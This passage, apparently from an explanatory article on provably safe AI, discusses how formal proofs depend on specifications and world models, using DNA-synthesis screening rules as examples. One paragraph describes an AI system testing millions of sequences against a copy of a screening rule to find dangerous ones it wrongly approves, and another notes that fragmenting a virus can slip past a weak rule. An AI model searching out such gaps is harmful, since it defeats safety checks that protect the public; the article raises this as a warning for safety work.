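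But the hypothesis was an unusually good target. It states that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century, and it refers to nothing outside mathematics. For a DNA laboratory, somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and whether the world model matches real biology. Ammann makes the same point about ARIA's tools, saying that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

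Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with these by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates disagree. For example, given the 50-letter rule and a similar 30-letter rule, it might produce an order of 40-letter fragments that only the stricter rule rejects. A biologist could then decide which verdict is right without reading either formula.

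There is already some evidence that AI can broaden a specification. Lim and colleagues built AI-written tests for software libraries that cover far more of each library than the existing tests did. But they measured only this coverage, not how often the tests require the wrong behaviour, an error rate that would matter more for a safety specification.

Proofs that are easy to produce expose requirements that are too strict, because the proof fails and the tool may return a counterexample. The Reluplex researchers discovered this way that one of their requirements for ACAS Xu was mistaken. Requirements that are too weak go unnoticed because the proof succeeds. The 50-letter rule, for example, would pass every check even though it lets through a virus in 40-letter pieces.

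AI-written world models have a similar weakness. A language model can write a program that describes, say, how a disease spreads, and experts can read it and compare its predictions with data. For machine-learned models, Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking whether the models give enough weight to theories from the scientific literature. This would catch a model that had missed something scientists know, but not one that had missed something scientists have missed too.

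Mistakes also matter more when a capable system is searching for them, whether on an attacker's behalf or to maximise a score. Suppose a screening rule wrongly approves one dangerous sequence in a million. It will almost certainly reject a single dangerous sequence that a customer picks at random. But an AI system that can test ten million of them against a copy of the rule will find about ten that pass. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this problem under the name of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

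Proofs that are quick to produce make it practical to be more cautious. Engineers can prove the same property against a hundred world models instead of one, or replace an assumed value with a wide range of values and check whether the proof still holds. When an accident reveals a missing variable, they can add it and have a new proof in hours or days, whereas the seL4 team needed years for its first one. The slowest step is then likely to be working out what the model left out.
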